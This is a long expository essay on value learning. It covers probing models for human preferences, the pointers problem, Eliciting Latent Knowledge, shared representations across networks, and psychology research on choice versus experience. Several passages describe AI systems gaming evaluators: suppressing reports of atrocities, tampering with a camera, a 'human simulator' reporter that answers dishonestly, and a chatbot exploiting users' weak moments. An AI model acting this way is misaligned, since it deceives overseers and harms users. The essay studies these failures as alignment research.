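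A model's representation of a person is different from whatever guides the model's own actions, even if the two use some of the same concepts. This distinction also matters in research on preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes, fitted utility functions to the choices and found that probes could predict those utilities from the models' activations. The utilities describe the models' own choices, which may differ from what the models would predict a particular person wants.

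A person's preferences and goals are also harder to probe for than emotions. Stories often mention that someone is afraid, but rarely how much sleep they would give up to watch another episode. Researchers also have to choose labels to train the probe, and the probe inherits any faults in those labels, as a brain decoder does. The same model might contain one direction for what the man chooses and another for what he says in the morning.

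### From a predictive direction to a safe target

A probe's score can predict a label well and still be a poor thing to maximise. Suppose that researchers train a probe to detect whether characters in stories are satisfied, and that the characters' statements about their satisfaction are true 95% of the time. A probe that detected only whether characters say they are satisfied would be right 95% of the time. But a system that searched for plans with high scores could succeed by getting people to say they were satisfied, even if they weren't.

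Changing the activations might not expose the mistake. If researchers strengthened the direction and the model then predicted a cheerful remark, the direction could represent either satisfaction or saying the right thing. A better test would use stories in which a person's feelings differ from his words, such as one about a guest who praises a meal he hated. If the probe followed the guest's feelings and not his words, researchers would have more reason to trust it. An extensive search could still find situations unlike any in the test, where the direction represented something else.

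To be a safe target, a quantity would have to keep its meaning under that kind of pressure and also represent the right thing. A perfect measure of how much the man enjoys his evening would still leave out the next day and any wish he has to be someone who goes to bed on time.

Even a complete and accurate model of a person's values would not make a system serve them. A chatbot trained to increase viewing time could correctly represent that a user would rather sleep, and use that information to offer another episode when the user is least likely to resist.

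## Connecting human concepts to the world

Even if researchers found the part of a model that represents a person's values, a system acting on those values would still have to work out what they refer to in the world. The man with the television series wants to be rested, and he judges this by how he feels. A capable system might track his hormones, brain waves and reaction times, with nothing in its model labelled "rested". If it gave him a stimulant that made him feel fresh after four hours' sleep, he would wrongly believe he was rested. To avoid this, the system has to identify which quantities in its own model, if any, correspond to his idea of rest.

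The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. As he explains in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), people's values are about things as they picture them, but people want those things to be real, not just believed in. A system that helps them will have a different and probably better picture of the world.

### Atrocities, strangers and ghosts

Wentworth imagines ranking possible worlds from pictures that a system shows him. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention, and the pictures don't show it. He ranks that world as highly as the same world without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second. In a few other worlds, he sees mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, and ranks those worlds low. The system may infer that he wants mass killings kept out of the news.

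Suppose a person gives an atrocity a value of −100 and thinks there is a 2% chance that one is happening even when the news is quiet.

| World | Real value | The person's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No atrocity | 0 | −2 |
| Atrocity, reported | −100 | −100 |
| Atrocity, unreported | −100 | −2 |

Starting from the reported atrocity, a system that maximised the estimate would gain 98 either by ending the killing or by suppressing the reports. It would suppress the reports if that were slightly easier. Raters who see only part of an outcome make the same kind of mistake, but showing people more isn't enough here, because nobody can look over a whole world. The system would have to know what to draw their attention to.

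People also care about strangers. Someone in London can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever making a choice that affects the stranger, or even thinking about them. If the Londoner's utility is a sum of terms, one for each person's happiness, then choices that don't affect the stranger don't depend on the stranger's term, so the Londoner's choices contain no evidence of this value. A scanner would also find no feeling about the stranger to measure.

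Hindsight doesn't always help either. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If an engineer took the plaque off at the last minute, the customers would not get what they wanted, and they might never find out.

His strangest case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely thinking they are. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines whether the wish has come true.

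### Why perfect access to evaluation is not enough

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers and never observes directly. People's eyes and ears receive light and sound, from which they infer trees, friends and other people's moods. Call the latent variables in a person's model of the world Z, and everything the person has observed o. If U is the person's utility function, what they value is U(Z). But their choices and feelings depend on

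E[U(Z) | o]

which is their estimate of U(Z), given what they have observed and how they believe the world works.

In the atrocity example, even a perfect instrument for reading evaluations would show −2 in both quiet worlds. Averaging more readings wouldn't help, because the readings are already accurate. Wentworth assumes a person who reasons perfectly from their evidence and always maximises expected utility, so biases don't cause the difficulty either.

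The system therefore needs a model of the world as well as a reading of the person. If it uses the person's model, it inherits their mistakes about ghosts and much else. If it uses its own model, with variables W, it can't apply U directly, because U takes Z as its input. It needs a translation, f, that gives the value of Z for each possible value of W. It could then choose the action with the highest expected value of

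U(f(W))

according to its own beliefs. For the man, f would take hormones and brain waves and return how rested he is. Wentworth asks which f is right, if any, and what would make it right.

People can't avoid the problem by ranking the system's actions instead of pictures of the results, because they would have to predict what each action would do, using a model that may be wrong. Some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted the concepts of premodern thinkers.

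### Two kinds of reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a case where what people care about is as simple as possible. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show next from the camera's recording and a possible sequence of actions. The system then searches for action sequences whose predicted videos people would approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and may work by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

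If the predictor can forecast the video after such a trick, it must represent the trick in some form. The developers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Training could produce a direct translator, which uses the predictor's variables to determine where the diamond is and puts the answer in human terms. It could instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

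Suppose the developers train on 1,000 questions that people answer correctly. They then ask 1,000 harder questions, including 50 about tricks that would fool people but not the predictor.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers that match people's labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harder questions answered correctly | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harder answers that would match people's labels | 950 | 1,000 |

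The reporters differ only on the 50 questions where people are wrong, and nobody can supply correct labels for those. If the developers added the harder questions to the training data with people's answers as labels, they would reward the human simulator for its errors.

Nothing in the data guarantees that training will find the translator, although Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this claim in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. A training method that has no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training may then produce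 one that predicts the evaluator's answers instead of giving honest ones. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a system can learn their pattern, every system that always earns the highest available reward will be dishonest.

The first of these results shows that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that examine how a system works inside. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when no one has to translate between different concepts.

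### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any conceivable situation in which it would fail. In one remedy, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator knows the trick, and so can correctly label cases that an observer would get wrong. These labels would penalise a reporter that predicted an ordinary observer's beliefs, but not one that predicted what an observer would believe after checking for every trick that people could invent. That second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that people don't know.

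Developers could also penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only the links between two sets of variables. If the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and the translator takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator. But the translator grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on people. If a much larger predictor needed a translator of 50 million bits, the same penalty would favour the simulator.

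Penalising slow reporters can fail too. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal it only if the theft can go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is not yet settled. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could say at that point that the diamond is safe, and be wrong.

A more ambitious idea is for people to adopt the system's model of the world, with help from other AI systems, and label the cases themselves. However, the model that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video but might not know how to tell whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy differences, in which the system's variables match no concept people would recognise, than about tidy ones, such as a system that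 models the world as atoms.

In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues still treat the problem as open in 2026 and offer no solution. Even a good translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans that contain all the information needed to locate the diamond, but with some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was.

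### Revising concepts

The diamond is an easy case because everyone agrees what a diamond is and where it ought to be. "Ghost" is harder because nobody can translate it into a correct description of the world. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, replies in a comment on Wentworth's post that researchers shouldn't impose a translation from outside, because people have preferences about how to deal with a concept that doesn't match the world.

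Demski argues from the user's point of view that a system can know their utility function perfectly and still make plans they have good reason to reject, for example if it believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and they don't trust that belief. Replacing the user's beliefs with the system's is an improvement only if the user has reason to trust the system. But people's own beliefs are often poor, so Demski wants a system to learn the standards by which people think they ought to revise their beliefs and concepts, rather than copy the beliefs they already have.

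Suppose a woman lights incense to please her ancestors' ghosts. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might stop, or she might carry on out of respect for her family. She might also decide that she had always cared mainly about remembering the dead. Physics can't determine which response is right. Demski thinks a system should find out how she believes such questions should be settled, and settle them that way.

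Depression is a more practical example. People often think of it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and exhaustion, but many psychologists think of it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. A system with the second view might have no single quantity to reduce. On Demski's approach, it could use its own more detailed model if people had good reason, by their own standards, to think the model tracked what they cared about. Similarly, patients may already trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own. The system's estimate has to track a patient's condition rather than their opinion of it, because a system that aimed to improve that opinion could succeed by convincing patients they were cured.

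This handles the case of the ghosts better than any fixed dictionary, but it is hard to put into practice. People's standards may conflict or leave a question unsettled, as the man's do about late-night television. A system would also have to learn the standards from evidence such as people's verdicts on proposed revisions. It could instead learn to propose revisions that people would accept, whether or not they met those standards. The same problem arose with the two reporters.

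Wentworth accepts that people's own standards matter where a translation fails. But he thinks there is probably a general method for matching concepts between models, which would report an error when it found no match. Demski's approach would then only have to handle the errors, which would help a great deal if they were rare. This would also limit the damage when a concept had no match. For example, someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still have many reasons to protect their family.

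Another commenter asks why this should be difficult for a system that understands English, since people could tell it what they mean. Others reply that the same words can stand for different concepts. A person who asks for a fusion power generator may take safety features for granted, while the system's concept covers only what makes fusion efficient. One participant distinguishes two kinds of understanding. A system might use "diamond" for the same objects as people do, or it might only be very good at predicting how people respond to the word, which is all a human simulator needs.

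### Whether different learners share concepts

Wentworth's confidence rests on what he calls natural abstractions, concepts that very different learners would arrive at because the world contains the patterns they describe. For example, examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien or a very different AI system would probably notice the pattern. If most of the things people value are natural abstractions, a capable system will already represent them, and the translation may be fairly simple.

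The closest large-scale evidence comes from tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks improve, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text (*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026).

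In one common test, researchers give two networks the same 1,000 items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each item, they list the ten others that each network represents as most similar and count how many appear on both lists. If three do, the overlap is 30%. Unrelated networks would overlap by about 1%.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate such similarity scores. One cause is that researchers compare many layers and combine the results. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304, so a search for the best match is more likely to find a high score by luck in the larger networks. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to estimate how high each score would be by chance, then corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in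 the networks' overall arrangement of items disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, even between pictures and text, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

This difference could matter a great deal for values. Suppose one network places contentment, relief and resignation at 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and another places them at 1, 2 and 40. Each state has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But a system that counted everything within 5 of contentment as "satisfied" would include resignation in the first network and exclude it in the second.

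Researchers disagree about how to interpret these tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast alone doesn't show that convergence is only local. Neighbour overlap also drops sharply when researchers use many more items, which some take as a sign that networks share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to the test. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer distinctions.

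There is also little evidence about the kind of network that would run the vault. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had tested the hypothesis mainly on networks for pictures and language, and hardly at all on networks that predict the effects of actions.

These studies compare networks with one another, but value learning needs networks that share concepts with people. The 2025 comparison of a model's judgements of videos with viewers' brain activity is more relevant, but it concerned people's reactions to clips, not what they value in the world. Networks that learn from human text and photographs may well pick up human concepts, which is useful. But because their training data came from people, their agreement is weak evidence that a system trained on other data would find those concepts too.

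*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar internal structure doesn't show that two networks represent the same thing. Philosophers call one form of this the disjunction problem. If part of a network becomes active for diamonds and also for convincing fakes, it may represent diamonds and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "diamond or convincing fake" and always be right. Even if two networks matched perfectly in which pictures they treat as alike, that wouldn't settle which of these they represent. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account how networks use their representations in tasks.

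Even if networks and people shared all their concepts, developers would still have to get the system to use the right one. A system that predicts both vaults and people needs a concept of where the diamond is and another of where people think it is. Both are natural abstractions, and they lead to the same answer on all 1,000 training questions. Wentworth argues this in reply to the commenter who thought English would be enough: a system may well contain a variable for what someone means, but its developers still need a way to identify that variable before they can train the system to act on it.

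## When choices and experience disagree

A system that had connected the man's idea of rest to the right quantities in the world would still have to decide what to do when his choices and his experience conflict. He may start an episode on a night when he would feel better overall if he slept. Psychologists and economists have studied such conflicts in experiments and surveys. Some arise because people misjudge how something felt or will feel, and others because people care about more than how they feel.

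### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat. Although the short trial involved less total pain, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

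The explanation lies in how people remember such episodes. Their verdict afterwards is close to an average of the worst moment and the last moment, and the length of the episode makes little difference. During the trials, the students reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and it then fell by 2.65 as the water warmed. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, the two averages are

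short trial: (8.44 + 8.44) / 2 = 8.4

long trial: (8.34 + 5.69) / 2 = 7.0

so the long trial leaves a better memory. But the extra 30 seconds, at an average discomfort of about 7, only added pain. If we add up the moments, as *Back to Bentham?* does to calculate total utility, the long trial is clearly worse.

The pattern of choices supports this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, as did 5 of the other 11, who felt little or no relief. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice. In a repeat of the experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

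Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that the students would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but it is hard to think of a good reason to want the extra pain. A system that applied the noisy-rationality formula to these choices would assign the long trial a value ln(22/10), or 0.79, higher than the short one.

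### Forecasting feelings

The students had just experienced both options. People often have to choose between things they have never tried, so they rely on forecasts of how they will feel. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", a tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings.

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked students at the University of Texas to rate their general happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a romantic breakup rated theirs at 5.27 and predicted that it would be 3.89 two months after one. Students who had broken up with someone within the past two months rated theirs at 5.42, about the same as the students who had never been through a breakup. Students without a partner were much better at predicting how happy they would be in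 a relationship: they predicted 5.79, and students in relationships reported between 5.7 and 5.9.

Gilbert and colleagues think people recover from bad events partly by reinterpreting them, for example by deciding that a former partner was never right for them, and don't foresee doing this. People also focus on the event and forget that the rest of life will go on. But the forecasts and the reports came from different students, and some of those reporting may have ended the relationship themselves. The researchers therefore also studied professors who had sought a permanent post, which nobody wants to be refused. Junior professors predicted a happiness of 3.42 in the five years after a refusal, while those who had been refused reported 4.71, a figure based on only seven people.

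Researchers dispute the size of the bias. According to *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Levine and colleagues attribute much of it to the questionnaires, which ask people how they will feel in general. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people forecast their feelings about an event more accurately than their general feelings after it. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people underestimated their feelings or predicted them correctly, and calls the idea of a general error too simple.

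People seem to forecast their everyday feelings fairly well. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. The forecasts were higher than ratings made during the day by about 3 points for positive feelings and 6 for negative ones. The error for negative feelings disappeared when forecasts were compared with how people remembered the day that evening. Forecasts and memories may agree because they share biases, so a system that checked one against the other could overestimate the accuracy of both.

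The forecasts were less useful for telling one day from another. When people predicted that a day would be 10 points more pleasant than their usual day, it was only about 3 points more pleasant on average. A system should therefore treat people's predictions of unusually good or bad days as exaggerated.

The man could be making a related error called projection bias, which Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defines as exaggerating how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If he feels wide awake at bedtime, he may find it hard to imagine how much he will wish he had slept.

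### Choosing the less happy option

Forecasting errors can't explain why someone would choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues looked for such choices in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They described pairs of options to 2,699 Americans and asked which option they thought they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only 6 hours.

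The answers to the two questions agreed 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements were in the same direction. The table shows some of the results for students at Cornell University, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Options | Most common reversal | Opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% expected more happiness from the interest but chose the career | 3% |
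| More sleep or more income | 23% expected more happiness from sleep but chose the income | 1% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 22% expected more happiness at the sociable college but chose the selective one | 3% |
| Socialising or sleep | 17% expected more happiness from sleep but chose to socialise | 6% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% expected more happiness from the apple but chose the orange | 2% |

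In every case where one option offered more money, more people chose it than predicted it would make them happier. Choices and predictions also often disagreed in decisions that students had described as important in their lives, such as which college to attend.

To find out what else mattered, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, each on a seven-point scale. They then estimated how far a one-point advantage on each aspect moved a student's choice on a six-point scale, with the other aspects held constant.

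| Aspect of life | Effect of a one-point advantage |
|---|---|
| Own happiness | 0.46 |
| Sense of purpose | 0.12 |
| Control over one's life | 0.08 |
| Family's happiness | 0.08 |
| Social status | 0.06 |

Expected happiness was by far the strongest influence, but a four-point advantage in purpose would slightly outweigh a one-point advantage in happiness (0.48 to 0.46). These weights are rough, because aspects listed earlier in the questionnaire got larger weights and the researchers may have left out aspects that matter.

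The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the disagreement. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the share of people who chose an option and the share who expected it to bring more happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, which weakens the finding but doesn't remove it.

### Two readings of a reversal

We can read a reversal as a mistake in choosing, or as a sign that the person values something besides happiness. Choosing the long trial in cold water looks like a mistake, since the extra pain served no purpose. A student who chooses a career to support their parents may not be making a mistake, even if they expect to enjoy it less than another.

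When asked about any reversals they might have made, only 7% of the students said these were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived pleasure against a long-term goal. But the experiments on choice blindness showed that people are good at producing reasons for their choices after the fact. Some psychologists also see similar reversals as mistakes. Hsee and colleagues' account, lay rationalism, is that people give too much weight to things they can easily measure, such as a salary, and too little to how they will feel.

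Weakness of will could explain some of the choices. When the researchers asked people which option they would want themselves to choose, their answer differed from their predicted choice in 28% of cases. When the researchers left these cases out, purpose, control and the other aspects still helped to explain people's choices, so weakness of will can't be the whole explanation.

Social pressure could also lead people to choose something they don't prefer. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) reply in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, that such pressure would probably push people towards the lower-paid option, whereas the reversals went towards the higher-paid one. Their reply is plausible for a choice between money and family, but some students may feel pressure from their parents to earn more.

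### Experience, choice or reflection

The best argument for relying on experience is that people often choose something for the experience they expect from it, and they can be wrong. People who repeat the long trial are trying to avoid discomfort, but their memories mislead them, so a system that followed their choices would cause them more discomfort. Ratings made at the time would also reveal the harm to the patient with amnesia, who keeps using the toaster that shocks him.

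An advantage of relying on choices is that they can reflect things that no measure of happiness includes. For example, a person may take a less pleasant job because it will pay for a parent's care. A system that overruled this choice would impose its own theory of what the person's life is for. This argument is weakest when the person has false beliefs or can't resist a temptation, which is also when a system would be most useful.

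The best-known argument that experience isn't all that matters is the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine. The machine would guarantee a person complete happiness for life, and the person wouldn't know that their experiences weren't real. Anyone who would refuse to be connected seems to care about something besides happiness, such as having real friends.

Later experiments suggest that some people refuse for other reasons. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Many said they would stay. This is hard to explain if they care strongly about reality, but makes sense if they are attached to the life they know. Dan Weijers (2014) reduced the influence of this attachment by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time in both kinds of life, and found opinion much more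 evenly divided than in Nozick's original case. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that improves people's experiences while they keep living in the real world. More people accepted the pill than the machine, so contact with reality does seem to matter to some people.

A defender of experience can also call refusing the machine a mistake, like choosing the long trial, but only by assuming that happiness is all that matters, which is the point in dispute. The students in the cold-water experiment were relying on a misleading memory, and an accurate comparison of the two trials would probably have changed their minds, whereas Nozick's readers already know that the machine would make them happier.

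This difference suggests settling such conflicts by reflective endorsement, which means showing people the relevant facts and asking whether they stand by their choice. The students would probably no longer choose the extra 30 seconds of cold water, while many people would stand by a career they chose for its purpose. Reflection therefore distinguishes the two kinds of reversal better than choice or experience does.

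But an informed person can also have conflicting preferences. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor may add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that the patient remembers it less badly. Few patients would agree if the doctor explained the idea beforehand, but most of those who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. The first preference rests on an accurate description and the second on direct experience, and the researchers doubt there is a simple answer to which should count. The less unpleasant memory could also be useful if it made patients more willing to return for treatment.

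### Combining choices and reports

A system doesn't have to choose one source of evidence and ignore the others. The man's 80 episodes in 100 nights fit two explanations equally well: he prefers the episode, or he prefers sleep but feels a pull towards the episode. A morning report can help to separate them if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(report if he is pulled) / P(report if he prefers the episode)

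Suppose he would voice regret after watching an episode with probability 0.85 if he had preferred sleep but felt the pull, and 0.15 if he had preferred the episode. One report of regret then multiplies the odds that he preferred sleep by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. But perhaps he is tired and grumpy most mornings, and would voice regret with probability 0.80 even if he had preferred the episode. The same report would then multiply the odds by only 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06.

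The difference can change what the system should do. With the values used earlier, it should start the episode if the chance that he prefers it is above 54%. Suppose the system's initial estimate of that chance is 80%.

| How often he would voice regret if he preferred the episode | Chance that he prefers the episode, after one report of regret | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 41% | Help him get to sleep |
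| 80% | 79% | Start the episode |

The designers now have to make an assumption about his reports instead of his planning. The system can learn whether he feels a pull, but only because they have assumed how often he would complain without one. This may be progress, since people know something about how tired friends talk in the morning. But more reports won't correct a wrong assumption. If the system treats three complaints as independent evidence and assumes he would complain 15% of the time without a pull, it will multiply the odds that he feels one by 182. If the true rate is 80%, it should multiply them by only 1.2.

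Designers can look for evidence about how to interpret the reports. For instance, the system could record what he says on mornings after he went to bed on time. If he then complains about missing the episode, he probably complains whatever he does. If he complains only after watching, he may regret the choice, or he may just be tired. Asking him again after a good night's sleep would help separate regret from tiredness, but the system would then rely on his memory of the evening.

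Ratings made during the evening and the next day could add a third source of evidence. They would help most if their errors were independent of those in his other answers. A low mood rating and a complaint at breakfast may both reflect the same tiredness, so a system that counted them as two independent signs of regret would be too confident.

### Adding response times

A system can also record how long people take to choose. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, and slowly when the options seem about equally good. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices and times using the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If u is how much better option A is than option B, and a is the threshold, then

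P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as au grows. The choice probability is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 2a in the role of β. A cautious person has a high threshold, so they choose slowly and consistently.

Choices alone reveal only the product au, so they can't separate a strong preference from a cautious person. Decision times can, if the model is right. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives

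average choice / average decision time = u/a

Suppose two people each choose A 80% of the time, so the average choice is 0.6 for both. One takes 2 seconds on average and the other takes 6, so u/a is 0.3 for the faster person and 0.1 for the slower. If the noise is the same for both, these ratios and their choices imply that the strength of preference is 0.46 for the faster person and 0.26 for the slower.

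Response times add the most information when people nearly always make the same choice. The table uses a threshold of 1 and measures time in the model's own units.

| Strength of preference (u) | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Raising the strength of a preference from 3 to 5 hardly changes people's choices but cuts their response time by 40%. Response times could therefore help an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it shows them, because a slow skip suggests more interest than a fast one. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times helped a program find the option a person liked best with fewer errors. Response times added little for weak preferences.

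Other researchers have extended the idea. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to learn reward functions, assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics share a reward function. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also covers models of decision-making other than drift diffusion, and notes that many existing experiments contain usable time stamps. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

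Response times depend on more than preference. The 2024 method assumes that each person spends a fixed time taking in the options before starting to decide. That may be reasonable for pictures of snacks, but someone comparing two chatbot answers will take longer if the answers are long, and an interruption will add more time.

Response times may not separate the two explanations of the man's choices either. If the pull adds to the evidence for the episode just as real value does, the total is 1.39 under both explanations, and both predict the same choices and speeds. If the pull instead gives the episode a head start, he should choose the episode faster than he chooses sleep. That pattern would be informative, but an ordinary habit could also produce it.

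### When engagement rises and value falls

The man's problem is common among users of online platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study a platform that wants to benefit its users but measures their benefit by how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it, when the guest would rather the host took it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had contained salad.

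In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each item, such as a video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability q that the forward-looking self would still benefit from more. While it benefits, each item is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item could have been worth W elsewhere. If visiting is worthwhile at all, the average session and its net value work out as

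length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The user watches the p/(1 − p) items after having had enough. These items lengthen the session and lower its value. With v = 2 and W = 1, a platform could change its content as follows.

| Content | p | q | Average length of a visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 4 |
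| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 items | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | −4 |

Both of the middle changes lengthen visits from six items to nine, so they would score equally in an A/B test that measured only length, even though one makes users better off and the other makes them worse off. In the last row, a visit would do more harm than good, so the forward-looking self would stay away. The platform's engagement would rise steadily as its content became harder to resist, and then users would quit.

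In the model, the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, while both selves influence how long the visit lasts. A platform could therefore learn more from whether people come back, or from a small amount of other evidence about its content, than from another hour of viewing. The effect of features such as autoplay also depends on the content, much as the effect of automatically refilling a bowl depends on whether it holds crisps or salad.

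Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption, which the man might not accept on a night when he feels he plans too much. The model also assumes that the impulsive self plays no part in deciding whether to visit. If he opens his streaming service out of habit, even his return the next evening would be poor evidence that he wants to use it.
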